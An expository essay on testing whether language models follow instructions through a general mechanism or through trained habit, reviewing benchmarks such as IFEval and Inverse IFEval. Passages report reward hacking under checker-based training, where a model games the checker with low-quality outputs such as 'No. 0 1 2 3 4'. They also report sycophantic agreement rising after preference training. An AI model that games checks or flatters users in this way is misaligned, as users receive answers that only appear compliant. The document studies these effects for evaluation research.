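# Counter-conventional, rewording and composition tests as evidence that language models follow instructions by a general mechanism

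## Following an instruction and repeating a trained habit

Instruction following is a language model's ability to produce responses that meet the requirements stated in a request. Researchers usually measure it by giving a model many requests and counting the responses that comply. This count does not show whether the model acted on the instruction or complied only because the required behaviour was something it tends to do anyway. Researchers have built several kinds of test to separate these possibilities. Counter-conventional tests require behaviour that goes against the model's training, rewording tests put one requirement into different words, and composition tests combine familiar requirements in ways the model has not seen before.

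Formatting gives a simple case. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, published a set of test prompts that go against common training practice. One asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique and forbids multiple paragraphs, numbered lists and bulleted lists. A model with a strong tendency to itemise will answer with a list all the same. The authors print a failure of this kind on a similar prompt. They told GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI, to describe at least twenty-three high-protein foods and to "strictly avoid using bullet point format". It returned a numbered list that began with chicken breast and Greek yogurt. (Numbers are not bullets, and a lenient grader might have let the answer pass. The authors counted it as a failure.)

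A model that uses bullet points whether the user requests or forbids them would score perfectly on the instruction "use bullet points", but that score would be no evidence that the instruction had any effect. Testing for an effect requires a request where following the instruction and following the habit lead to different responses. A single failure on such a request also proves little, since even GPT-OSS-120B, which was near the top of the models compared, scored about 72 out of 100 on the English prompts of this type.

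### How a model acquires conventions

A convention is a way of responding that training has made the default, such as answering correctly or using bullet points. Models learn conventions at every stage of training. The stages are easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute released the training data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

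The model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. At this point it continues text in the way such text usually continues, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. It follows the conventions of written material in general, such as recipes listing their ingredients and encyclopedias making statements that are mostly true. The Olmo developers then added a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens that included some instructions and worked reasoning, so even their "base" model had been trained on some requests paired with answers.

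Supervised fine-tuning narrows this down by training the model on requests paired with good answers, which it learns to predict. The developers of Olmo 3 used about 2.27 million such examples for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning version, and other language models wrote many of the answers. About 359,000 of the examples set precise requirements for the form of the answer, and for these the developers kept only responses that a program had confirmed met the requirements.

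Whoever writes the answers follows a standard for what a good answer looks like. Zhang, Lei and their co-authors, who worked with teams of annotators on this sort of data, report that annotation rules typically call for bullet points or paragraphs when a user wants advice from several angles, comments in code, and correct answers in nearly all cases. They report this from experience and give no counts, but it fits the failures they show.

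In preference training, which comes next, developers take two answers to the same request, mark one as better, and adjust the model to make the better one more likely. Some train a separate preference model to do the marking. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked at 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train several popular preference models. Where only one answer had list-style formatting, human annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers also rewrote answers so that the two versions differed mainly in structure, and preference models favoured the structured version in 89.5% of cases. The two percentages come from different material, so the gap between them does not measure how much the models amplify human preferences. Human raters also mostly preferred the structured version in the rewritten pairs. So the preference for lists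 is at least partly human, and training passes it on to the model as a default. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, had earlier found similar preferences for bold text, links and emojis.

Conventions can govern what a response says as well as its layout. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically with users more than doubled after preference training, and that the increase persisted through the next stage.

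That last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) apply it to instructions in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. A constraint is one requirement on a response, such as "use exactly eight words", and a checker is a program that decides, without human or model judgement, whether a response meets the constraint. They took ordinary requests, appended one or more constraints to each, and sampled sixteen responses per prompt. They then ran the checkers and shifted the model towards the responses that earned more reward.

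This stage creates a new convention, although one might expect it to weaken conventions because it trains compliance directly. Pyatkin and her co-authors noticed that models trained this way tend to put the constraint ahead of the recipe when a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word occurs twice. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in five small model set-ups. Training on checker rewards raised the average share of satisfied constraints from 27% to 45%, but answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 on a ten-point scale. A model can thus acquire a habit of satisfying checkable requirements that looks much like instruction-following from the outside.

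### IFEval and its scores

The best-known test of instruction following is IFEval, which was built at Google and introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It uses only constraints that a short program can check. Human raters are slow and disagree with one another, while a model judge (a language model that scores another model's response) is cheaper but may be biased or wrong. IFEval's 25 types of constraint include a minimum number of words, a required or forbidden keyword, an exact number of bullet points, output in JSON (a data format), a title in double angle brackets, all lowercase letters, and no commas.

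Each of the 541 prompts combines an ordinary task with one to three such constraints. The authors added randomly chosen constraints to a base request, used a language model to help remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and then edited the results by hand. They rephrased the prompts because uniform wording would have made it impossible to tell whether a model was good at following an instruction or only at "a certain phrasing of the instruction".

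The per-constraint rate is the share of individual constraints met, and the all-constraints rate is the share of responses that meet every constraint in their prompt. GPT-4 scored 83.6% on the first and 76.9% on the second. Even simple checkers make mistakes. For example, an exact text match can miss a required closing sentence if the model prints it in bold. The paper therefore also reports a looser score, which accepts a response that passes once its first line, last line or formatting marks are removed. The looser score can wrongly pass a response, because removing a line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

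Many requirements cannot be checked by a program, so researchers still rely on model judges for those. *Inverse IFEval* compared its first judge with scores that human experts had verified and found it 88% accurate. Choosing a different judge model and prompt for each type of instruction raised accuracy to 98%.

Scores on IFEval have since risen close to the maximum. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 95.9% for GPT-5 in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. With a score this high, the wording of the prompt must be influencing the output. A model that ignored its instructions entirely would sometimes use bullets, but it would seldom use exactly the number requested, and it would hardly ever write a whole response without commas.

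It remains unclear how far that influence extends beyond the kinds of instruction in the test, because developers train on the same kinds. Pyatkin and her co-authors note that developers usually improve this ability by generating training examples for it, and that the makers of Nemotron-4 340B built theirs from IFEval's own list of constraints. In a data-mixing experiment, Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned an earlier Olmo model on a base set of 100,000 examples and got an IFEval score of 35.7. Adding up to 100,000 examples with precise constraints raised it to 70.4. Adding general chat data raised it only to 48.8, but this shows that the score can improve without targeted practice.

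Models score lower when the constraints are new. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 constraint types outside IFEval's list and released them as a benchmark called IFBench. In the Olmo developers' tests, their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 93.8 on IFEval and 68.1 on IFBench, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B scored 86.5 and 37.3. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute gaps like these to overfitting to a small set of constraints. That is plausible, but they also chose the new constraints to be hard. One requires two declarative sentences for every question, and a model that understands this may still fail by losing count, which has little to do with how it treats instructions.

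A model can also score high while failing in ways that the prompts or checkers do not test. When Dong and colleagues required GPT-5 to pass ten closely related prompts together, its score dropped to 78.4%. Checkers can also miss poor answers because they test only the constraint. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to a request without the constraint received a quality rating of 9.33 out of 10. When told to include exactly five numbers in its answer to the same request, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The checker gave this reply full credit, but the model judges rated its quality at 2.00. Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation service, reports instruction following through IFBench's checker scores alone, so its results may not reveal such failures.

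### Three explanations of compliance

When a model complies, there are three broad accounts of what happened.

- Habit: the model produces its conventional response, or reacts to familiar wording, whatever the instruction says. It complies when the instruction and the convention happen to agree.
- Separate skills: the model has learned many particular kinds of instruction, such as word limits and forbidden keywords, with little shared between them. The instruction does guide the response, but only within the kinds it has learned.
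- General mechanism: one shared process turns the content of any instruction the model understands into behaviour. Training on some instructions then helps with others that have a different form.

Different accounts could be true of different instructions in the same model. For example, a model could use a well-practised skill to meet length limits but fall back on habit when a user forbids lists. Current research treats the question as open. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests whether an instruction's meaning or familiar surface patterns better explain the answer, and *Weight Patching* (2026) describes internal machinery that is partly shared by six IFEval tasks and partly specific to each. As indirect evidence, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that small, carefully selected training sets did worse on IFEval than the full data, and attributes this to lost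 coverage. This result is expected if models learn separate skills, because a model would lack any skill missing from its data, but it is also compatible with a general mechanism, which might need many varied examples to form.

The difference matters most when predicting what a model will do under an untested instruction. A hospital might want a model to write discharge letters that don't reveal the diagnosis, because relatives may open the post. Discharge letters normally state it. If habit explains the model's good record, that record is no help to the hospital, since earlier instructions asked for ordinary letters, and the diagnosis will probably appear. If the model has separate skills, the hospital should ask how close its instruction is to something in the training data. Practice at avoiding forbidden keywords might keep the name of the disease out of the letter but not the name of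 a drug that only people with the disease take. If the model has a general mechanism, the hospital only needs to establish that it understands the instruction and can write such a letter, and its record on quite different instructions becomes relevant evidence.

Safety assessors face the same problem. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of advanced models, uses IFEval to assess instruction following, but what the score implies about untested instructions depends on whether the model is following instructions or repeating trained habits. Collecting failures does not settle this. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) tested models on summarising company documents and found clear patterns in which instructions they violated, but could not isolate a single mechanism behind the violations. A company with such a record knows which past instructions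 failed but has little basis for predicting whether a model will follow a new one.

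## What each explanation predicts

A test can distinguish between habit, separate skills and a general mechanism only where they predict different results. A little notation makes those differences easier to state.

### Notation and predictions

Let x be the underlying request, such as one for advice on building a good physique. Let c be the content of an added instruction, for example that the answer must not contain a list, and let w be the user's wording of it. "No lists, please" and "write this as continuous prose" have nearly the same c but different w. The conventional response, h(x), is the model's response to x with no added instruction, in this case an itemised list. Language models choose tokens partly at random, so h(x) is a range of responses, which a researcher can estimate by sending x alone many times.

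Let d(x, c) be the difficulty of writing a response to x that satisfies c, for a model that is acting on the instruction. For example, fitness advice is easy to write in prose but hard to write without the letter "e". Unusual responses are often harder to produce, so a researcher who ignores difficulty may mistake a hard task for a strong convention.

Under a general mechanism, the chance of compliance depends on difficulty alone:

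P(comply) = g(d(x, c)), where g falls as d rises.

Neither the wording w nor the distance from h(x) appears in this formula. A model should therefore comply equally with two equally hard instructions, even if only one of them agrees with the convention.

The habit explanation predicts that the compliance rate equals how often h(x) satisfies c, unless familiar words in w change the response. For example, the phrase "bullet points" might make bullet points more likely even when the instruction is "do not use bullet points".

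The separate-skills explanation predicts that compliance depends on difficulty for the kinds of instruction that training covered, and falls towards the habit rate for other kinds. But "kind" is vague, so if a model succeeds on a new constraint, a defender of this explanation can reply that the constraint belonged to a trained kind. Researchers therefore have to decide which constraints count as untrained before they run the test.

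| Test | Habit | Separate skills | General mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-conventional instruction | Fails, and the response keeps to the convention | Passes if training covered this kind of instruction | Passes as often as for an equally hard instruction that agrees with the convention |
| Rewording | No change where the convention decides the response; large changes where familiar words do | Little change while the wording still resembles the trained kind | No change beyond chance |
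| Prohibition | The forbidden item appears as often as usual, or more often because the prompt names it | Passes for practised prohibitions, such as forbidden keywords | Passes as often as for an equally hard positive requirement |
| Novel combination | Meets only the constraints that the convention already meets | May meet each constraint alone but lose some when they must work together | Falls only as far as the added difficulty explains |

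Following a counter-conventional instruction is good evidence against habit, but it can't separate a general mechanism from a skill that developers trained directly. Novel combinations of instructions can help separate the two, though a drop in performance is not certain even if the skills are separate. A model with one skill for avoiding commas and another for adding titles could apply both without any shared process. If it met each constraint 90% of the time and the failures were independent, it would meet both 81% of the time. A lower figure would suggest that the constraints interfere, but they may interfere for any writer, as when a user wants twelve keywords in a fifteen-word answer. Comparing novel combinations with trained ones of similar difficulty is therefore more useful.

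### Changing the wording and changing the content

The logic of these tests is older than current models. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*, as a method for testing language software that borrows from metamorphic testing in software engineering. In a metamorphic test, the tester needs to know how the output should change when the input changes, but not the correct output for any one input.

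CheckList has two such test types. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not change the output. For example, replacing one place name with another in a message to an airline should not affect whether a program classifies the message as positive or negative. One commercial system failed about a fifth of these tests. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to the message should not make its classification more positive.

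Rewording an instruction is an invariance test, because it changes w and holds c fixed. A directional test changes c and leaves w almost the same, for instance by deleting "not" from "do not use bullet points". Researchers need both tests, because a model that ignored the instruction and answered everything with h(x) would be perfectly invariant to wording.

In Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, experts slightly edited existing test items, usually changing the correct answer. For example, a true caption about two dogs facing each other becomes false when "two" becomes "three". The edit leaves nearly everything else in place, including any accidental feature that had let a model guess correctly. A model earns credit for "contrast consistency" only if it answers every item in a contrast set correctly.

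All-or-nothing scoring of this kind needs a baseline because chance failures accumulate. A model that passes each item 90% of the time, with independent failures, passes a set of four only 66% of the time. GPT-5's score dropped to 78.4% on Dong and colleagues' sets of ten related prompts, but independent failures at its ordinary rate of 4.1% would have produced a score of about 66%, so the drop alone does not show that wording mattered. The natural baseline is resampling, which means sending one prompt repeatedly and counting how often every response passes. Rewording hurts performance only if a model does worse on ten versions of the instruction than on ten repeats of one version.

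Another control addresses the possibility that words influence a response merely by being in the prompt. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* used two prompts that contained the same list of rare letter pairs. One asked for an ordinary English story, and the other described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If exposure to the pairs were enough, both stories should be full of them. The paper predicted some effect from exposure and a much larger one from the instruction, and most of the models showed this pattern.

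### The direction of errors

A pass rate counts all failures alike, but the wrong answers themselves are evidence of why a model failed. Suppose a user tells a model to add two numbers and report one more than the true sum. For 12 and 10, the required answer is 23. A model that follows the instruction but makes random slips might give scattered answers such as 24, 21 or 33. A model that falls back on convention will answer 22, the true sum, so its errors will cluster at h(x).

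Some instructions don't allow this analysis. A response can break the instruction "no lists" only by containing a list, so every failure looks like habit, whatever its cause. Studying the direction of errors requires a task that a model can fail in several different ways.

Even then, an answer of 22 has an innocent explanation, since a model could reach it by forgetting the last step. A matched control can estimate how often this happens. When the request is to add 12, 10 and 1, forgetting the last step again produces 22, but this time the convention favours 23. If 22 made up 3% of answers to the control and 20% of answers to the original request, forgetting would explain only a small part of the errors. (These percentages are only illustrative.)

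### How much a pass or a failure is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a model with a general mechanism follows a "no lists" instruction 90% of the time, and a model that relies on habit follows it 30% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 in favour of the general mechanism. An assessor who began with even odds would move to odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% probability that the model has a general mechanism.

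Multiplying by 3 for each pass is valid only if the passes are independent under each explanation, and passes on similar prompts usually aren't. For five passes on five "no lists" prompts, it would give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, and a probability above 99%. But the 30% for habit is an average over models that the assessor can't tell apart. Suppose that a fifth of habit-ruled models have a weak preference for lists and pass 90% of the time, while the rest pass 15% of the time. The average is still 30%, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3. The probability of n passes is then 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.8 × 0.15ⁿ under habit and 0.9ⁿ under the general mechanism.

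| Passes in a row | Ratio if the assessor multiplies | Correct ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 243 | 5.0 |

The correct ratio never exceeds 5, however many prompts the model passes, because one fifth of habit-ruled models have only a weak preference for lists and obey "no lists" exactly as often as a model with a general mechanism would. A few passes practically rule out the other four fifths, which have a strong preference for lists.

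*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. For a claim about how a system works, it defines a distance D, the average information each trial gives for telling the true mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false. Establishing the claim with an error rate of at most α takes at least log(1/α) / D trials on average. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. In the example, D is zero for "no lists" prompts because the habit-ruled models with a weak preference for lists produce the same results.

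The remedy is to add a different kind of test. A weak preference for lists does not help a model report one more than the true sum. If passing that task had its own ratio of 3, and the two kinds of result were independent under each explanation, the combined ratio would be 5 × 3 = 15. Assessors still have to look for hidden connections between tests that seem unrelated, since the same lenient model judge might have scored both.

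The figures above assume that the model can do the task. On that assumption, a failure has a probability of 70% under habit and 10% under a general mechanism, a ratio of 7 in favour of habit. If there is instead an even chance that the model can't do the task at all, the probability of failure is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85% under habit and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% under a general mechanism, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. The ratio for a pass stays at 3, because a model that passes can do the task.

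A failure regains most of its value as evidence if a competence control separately checks whether the model can do what the instruction requires. For "no lists", a researcher could give the model a list to turn into prose, or ask for advice on a subject where prose is already conventional. The control should be about as hard as the test. It should also check whether the model understands the instruction, for example by showing it two responses and asking which one obeys.

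Cognitive scientists draw a similar distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, its expression on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) observes that language model researchers almost always use this distinction to doubt good performance and seldom to excuse bad performance. There are grounds for both uses. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that models scored lower when the evaluation method made greater incidental demands, and that the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model that could not answer a test in the required format but may still have shown the ability in the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. However, a researcher who adds a new control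 after each failure can protect the claim of a general mechanism from any evidence against it, so the controls need to be fixed in advance.

### Behavioural and mechanistic generality

So far, "general" has meant two different things. A model has behavioural generality if it follows instructions of every kind, and mechanistic generality if it uses a single process for all the instructions it does follow. A model can have either one without the other.

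Behaviour can be general without a shared mechanism. The extreme case is "Blockhead", a hypothetical system from the philosopher Ned Block that mimics intelligence by looking up responses in an enormous memorised table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses it to illustrate the view that language models have no understanding. A more plausible case is a model with thousands of separate skills that together cover everything users request. *Position* (2026) notes that agents can likewise earn the same scores while using different strategies.

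He and colleagues built an exact example from two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without. At a chosen delay, the two networks have identical relations between input and output, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many trials are run, if those trials only set the input and read the output at that delay. With a noisy recording of one internal unit, the odds reached 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

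A model can also reach a correct result by a process other than the one the user specified. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave Qwen3-32B a step-by-step rule for adding five-digit numbers and told it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 sums right, but carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. A check of only the sums would have counted all 90 as successes.

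Conversely, a model might have a shared mechanism for following instructions but still follow them unreliably. It might turn the content of any instruction into a plan for its response, but a strong convention could then override the plan. Beckmann and Queloz argue that sophisticated mechanisms coexist with simple heuristics inside one model, and *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that competing circuits (groups of network components that together carry out some computation) may sometimes interfere with an ability the model has. In such a model, failures that lean towards the convention would be evidence of habit on those occasions, but not that the general mechanism is absent.

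It is also unclear what should count as one process. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuit-finding methods can recover circuits that differ in structure but implement the same computation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that, in small networks, several circuits can each reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly. The number of circuits a researcher finds therefore doesn't settle whether instructions share a mechanism.

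### The objection that any finite record fits endless rules

A more radical objection, drawn from Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that no number of passed tests could show which rule a model follows. In Kripke's example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 answers "68 + 57" with 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a function that equals the sum when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise, since every past answer fits both functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* notes that Kripke set out this argument without endorsing it.

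Barman and colleagues apply the argument to language models. A benchmark is a finite record of use, so a model that succeeds on it could be following any of many rules that differ on later cases. An equivalent of "quus" for instructions would be "satisfy c if a researcher has tested this instruction, and otherwise produce h(x)". A model with that rule would pass every test but still reveal the diagnosis in the hospital's discharge letters.

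The tests described here compare explanations that someone has named beforehand and that imply different probabilities for the results. A rule constructed afterwards to match the results gains no support from matching them, since one can construct endless others that match equally well and differ about the next case. The tests are not meant to refute Kripke's sceptic, and evidence that favours a general mechanism over habit would not do so. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic's worry is metaphysical, about whether any fact makes it true that a speaker meant "plus", and not about how anyone could know it.

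The reply makes every conclusion comparative. Gardner and colleagues concede that contrast sets can show that a model gets something wrong but can't confirm that it gets everything right. Passing the tests can make a general mechanism more likely relative to habit and separate skills, but an explanation nobody has thought of may fit the results just as well. Some "quus"-like rules are realistic. Barman and colleagues report that models trained on addition were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The appropriate response is to add such a rule to the list of rivals and test beyond the suspected boundary. One such rule, that a model follows only the kinds of instructions it was trained on, is already on the list as separate skills.

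Some philosophers would reject this whole approach because they think no test score could establish rule-following. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does, so producing outputs that conform to a pattern is not enough. Researchers in this literature ask a narrower question, whether the model's response depends on the content of the instruction, and they can test that without deciding what rule-following is.

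### A joint criterion

Gardner and colleagues advise writing contrast sets when a dataset is released, so that its authors can specify beforehand what would satisfy them that a model has the intended ability. The same practice suits the present question. The results of a model count as good evidence of a general mechanism if all of the following hold:

1. The model shows competence. It understands the instruction and can produce an equally demanding response when no convention stands in the way.
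2. Its output tracks content. When a small edit changes or reverses the requirement, the response changes to match, including where this means departing from h(x).
3. Rewording costs no more than resampling. Different wordings of one requirement produce no more failures than repeats of a single wording.
4. Success extends to constraints and combinations that were absent from training, at about the rate for trained ones of equal difficulty.
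5. Errors do not lean towards the convention more often than they do in a matched control where the convention favours the required answer.

A model may meet only some of these conditions. If it fails only on untrained constraints and combinations, separate skills are the better explanation. If its compliance drops mainly when familiar phrases are missing, it was probably reacting to those phrases. A model can also meet all five conditions for instructions about format but miss several for instructions to give false answers. The evidence for a general mechanism then covers only format.

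## Instructions that contradict trained conventions

The fitness-advice prompt comes from *Inverse IFEval*, a benchmark of counter-conventional instructions, which a model can obey only by departing from its conventional response, h(x). ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the company behind TikTok, built it with three Chinese universities. The team published it in September 2025, and a revised version appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

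### How Inverse IFEval inverts conventions

The eight types of item reverse conventions found in widely used fine-tuning datasets. In these datasets, answers are correct and readable, code follows best practice, familiar problems get their usual solutions, and prompts contain no mistakes.

| Type | Convention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Questions are sound | A multiple-choice question about television production whose correct answer, 1,520, is not among the options |
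| Intentional textual flaws | Text contains no errors | Answer in three sentences that contain one, two and three typos |
| Code without comments | Code includes explanatory comments | Write a command that exports a database, with no comments |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Advice comes in lists or paragraphs | Explain how to plan a one-week trip, with no list and no paragraph breaks |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | Answers are correct | Answer ten easy questions but get only five right |
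| Instructional induction | Familiar problems have a standard solution | Two friends run to the end of a 400-metre path at different speeds; how far did each run? |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | Instructions stay the same within a prompt | Several questions about gold and gemstones, all withdrawn, followed by "how many sides does a triangle have" |
| Counterfactual answering | Reference texts are true | Name the author of *The Hound of the Baskervilles* from a passage that credits H. G. Wells |

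Experts wrote the first examples of each type, which were kept only if reviewers from several professional backgrounds all accepted them. Language models then generated 20 candidates for each combination of type and subject. After automatic filtering for length and similarity, experts checked the remaining questions and wrote a scoring rubric for each. Including translations, the final set has 1,012 questions in 23 subjects, half in Chinese and half in English.

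The paper lists 198 questions for code without comments and 82 for formatting, but these counts are probably swapped. Its overall scores are averages weighted by the number of questions, and they come out right only if formatting has 198 questions and uncommented code has 82. Formatting is therefore probably the largest type and uncommented code the smallest.

A program could not score most of these items, so the authors used model judges and raised their accuracy from 88% to 98%. The 98% figure may be optimistic, because they chose the best judge for each type of item and describe no separate set of responses for checking those choices. o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were both judges and tested models, so some judges scored their own answers. At least one published verdict is puzzling, because the authors fault ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 for splitting its trip-planning answer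 into segments, but the answer as printed is one unbroken paragraph.

### Scores

The authors tested 22 models. In English, OpenAI's o3 at its high reasoning setting came first with 75.66 out of 100, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct came last with 30.43. The same two models were first and last in Chinese, with 76.52 and 31.42. Scores varied greatly by type, as the English results show.

| Type | Lowest score | Mean of 22 models | Highest score |
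|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 6 | 35 | 66 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 16 | 45 | 73 |
| Instructional induction | 38 | 54 | 71 |
| Intentional textual flaws | 14 | 60 | 88 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 14 | 60 | 94 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | 40 | 63 | 85 |
| Counterfactual answering | 46 | 70 | 85 |
| Code without comments | 62 | 78 | 86 |

One figure behind this table, DeepSeek-V3.1's score on deliberately incorrect answers, is doubtful. The September 2025 version of *Inverse IFEval* gives it as zero, but the conference version gives it as 28.7. The model's overall score is the same in both versions and is consistent with the zero.

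A model that produced h(x) regardless of the instruction would answer every easy question correctly, so it would score close to zero when told to give incorrect answers. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 94 on this type of instruction, so habit alone cannot explain its behaviour. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 14, much closer to the score expected from habit alone. A model can also do well on one type and badly on another. GPT-OSS-120B scored 72 on formatting and 33 on incorrect answers.

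Some models also scored much higher in one language than in the other, although the Chinese and English questions are translations of each other. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scored 70.62 in Chinese and 54.22 in English. The authors suggest that this model and GLM-4.5, which showed a smaller difference, do better in Chinese because Chinese developers made them. That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3, also from a Chinese developer, scored about 40 in both languages. A process that acted only on an instruction's content would produce equal scores in both languages, provided the model understood both versions and the tasks were equally hard for it.

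Few results are available for newer models. *Seed2.0*, ByteDance Seed's results page for the model family the company launched in early 2026, lists scores of 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash, 79.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 78.9 for Seed2.0 Pro, 72.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 72.3 for GPT-5.2. The best score is only about five points above o3's. ByteDance Seed made the benchmark and three of the nine models compared, and it published no breakdown by type or language. Developers have since released more capable models, so neither set of scores covers the most capable models now available.

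### What the items ask for

Only five of the eight types require a model to do something unconventional: textual flaws, uncommented code, unusual formatting, incorrect answers and counterfactual answering.

Question-correction items don't instruct the model to depart from anything. The television question offers four wrong totals, and a model earns credit for noticing this and giving the right one. This is useful, but it takes initiative more than obedience. In one failure shown in the paper, Claude Opus 4 worked out that an empty cup weighs 75 grams, noted that this was not an option, and chose 45 grams as a "reasonable middle value". A multiple-choice question implies that the reader should choose one of the options, so a model could fail these items by following instructions too literally.

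Instructional-induction items, which also don't ask for unusual behaviour, test whether a model answers the question asked or starts a calculation that usually goes with such questions. One prompt gave a car's weight as 1,500 kilograms, surrounded it with details about acceleration and air resistance, and then asked for the car's weight. Claude Opus 4 calculated 91 kilograms. This is good evidence of a problem-solving habit only.

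Items that modify an instruction test whether a model can tell which request still applies, and some are ambiguous. In one item, the user asks for a summary of a passage. After another passage, the user says not to summarise "for now" but to repeat the text below with three emojis. Claude Opus 4 gave both a summary and a passage with emojis. The summary counted as an error, though a reader could reasonably think that the second request applied only to the later text.

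Even among the five types that do require something unusual, it is sometimes doubtful that the instruction opposes a convention. "Code without comments" had the highest average score and the narrowest range, and several models that answer without reasoning did as well as the best reasoning models. These models may follow the instruction well, or they may often leave comments out anyway, especially in short pieces of code. The published example requests a database export command, which can be a single line that nobody would expect to include a comment. It also requires every variable name to consist of one letter and a number, so a model could fail the item even if it wrote no comments. The study did not measure how often each model comments its code when the prompt doesn't mention comments, which would have settled whether the instruction opposed a convention.

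Tests that ask for deliberately incorrect answers have a different problem. Developers train models to be honest, so a model might decline because it is following a principle that its developer ranked above the user's request, even though it registered the request. Giving false answers to someone who asked for them deceives nobody, but a model may still treat it as dishonest.

The paper prints only one failure of this type, and it does not look like a refusal. Doubao-Seed-1.6 was told to answer only one of five questions correctly, and it replied "Sun", "27", "Tokyo", "Russia" and "July 14", all correct, with no explanation. A model that objected to giving false answers would more likely have said so. Honesty also does not easily explain the Chinese scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the version that reasons first scored 93 and the version that does not scored 6, because Alibaba would have to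 have trained the two versions very differently on honesty. Still, the benchmark records only a score, so it cannot show how many of the other failures were refusals. It would help to count refusals separately from correct answers given without comment.

### The missing comparison with a model's defaults

*Inverse IFEval* has no matched controls in which following the convention would also satisfy the instruction, so a failure could reflect either inability or habit. Language models process text in tokens that often span several letters, which may make it hard to place an exact number of typos even without a preference for correct spelling. When asked to put one, two and three typos in successive sentences, Claude Opus 4 put none in the second and four in the third. Another prompt required the letter "b" after every word, and the model wrote "unifytb" for "unify". (*Inverse IFEval* classifies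 this item as counterfactual answering, though its prompt contains no false text.) A preference for conventional English could explain the missing typos in the second sentence, but not the extra typo in the third or the stray "t" in "unifytb".

Two later benchmarks measure the default directly. For *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) started from 910 questions, some from *Inverse IFEval*, and removed all formatting requirements. They recorded one answer from each model to each question and noted which of 66 formatting features, such as bullet lists or headings, it contained. A constraint opposes the model's default if it forbids a feature that was present or requires one that was absent. "No bullet points" can therefore oppose one model's default and agree with another's, even for the same question.

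Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B received 15,000 constraints one at a time. It met 86.8% of those that its default answer had violated and 91.3% of those that its default answer had already met. If habit decided the response, the first figure should be very low. The result is strong evidence that the instructions changed the format of this model's answers.

The remaining gap of 4.5 points is harder to interpret. The convention could make models less likely to comply, or the opposed constraints could be harder to satisfy, since adding a table takes more work than leaving one out. The measured gap could also understate the real one. The researchers sampled only one answer to each question, and a model might use a list in half of its answers, so they must have put some constraints in the wrong group. They also discarded the easiest instructions before the test, which probably lowered both rates.

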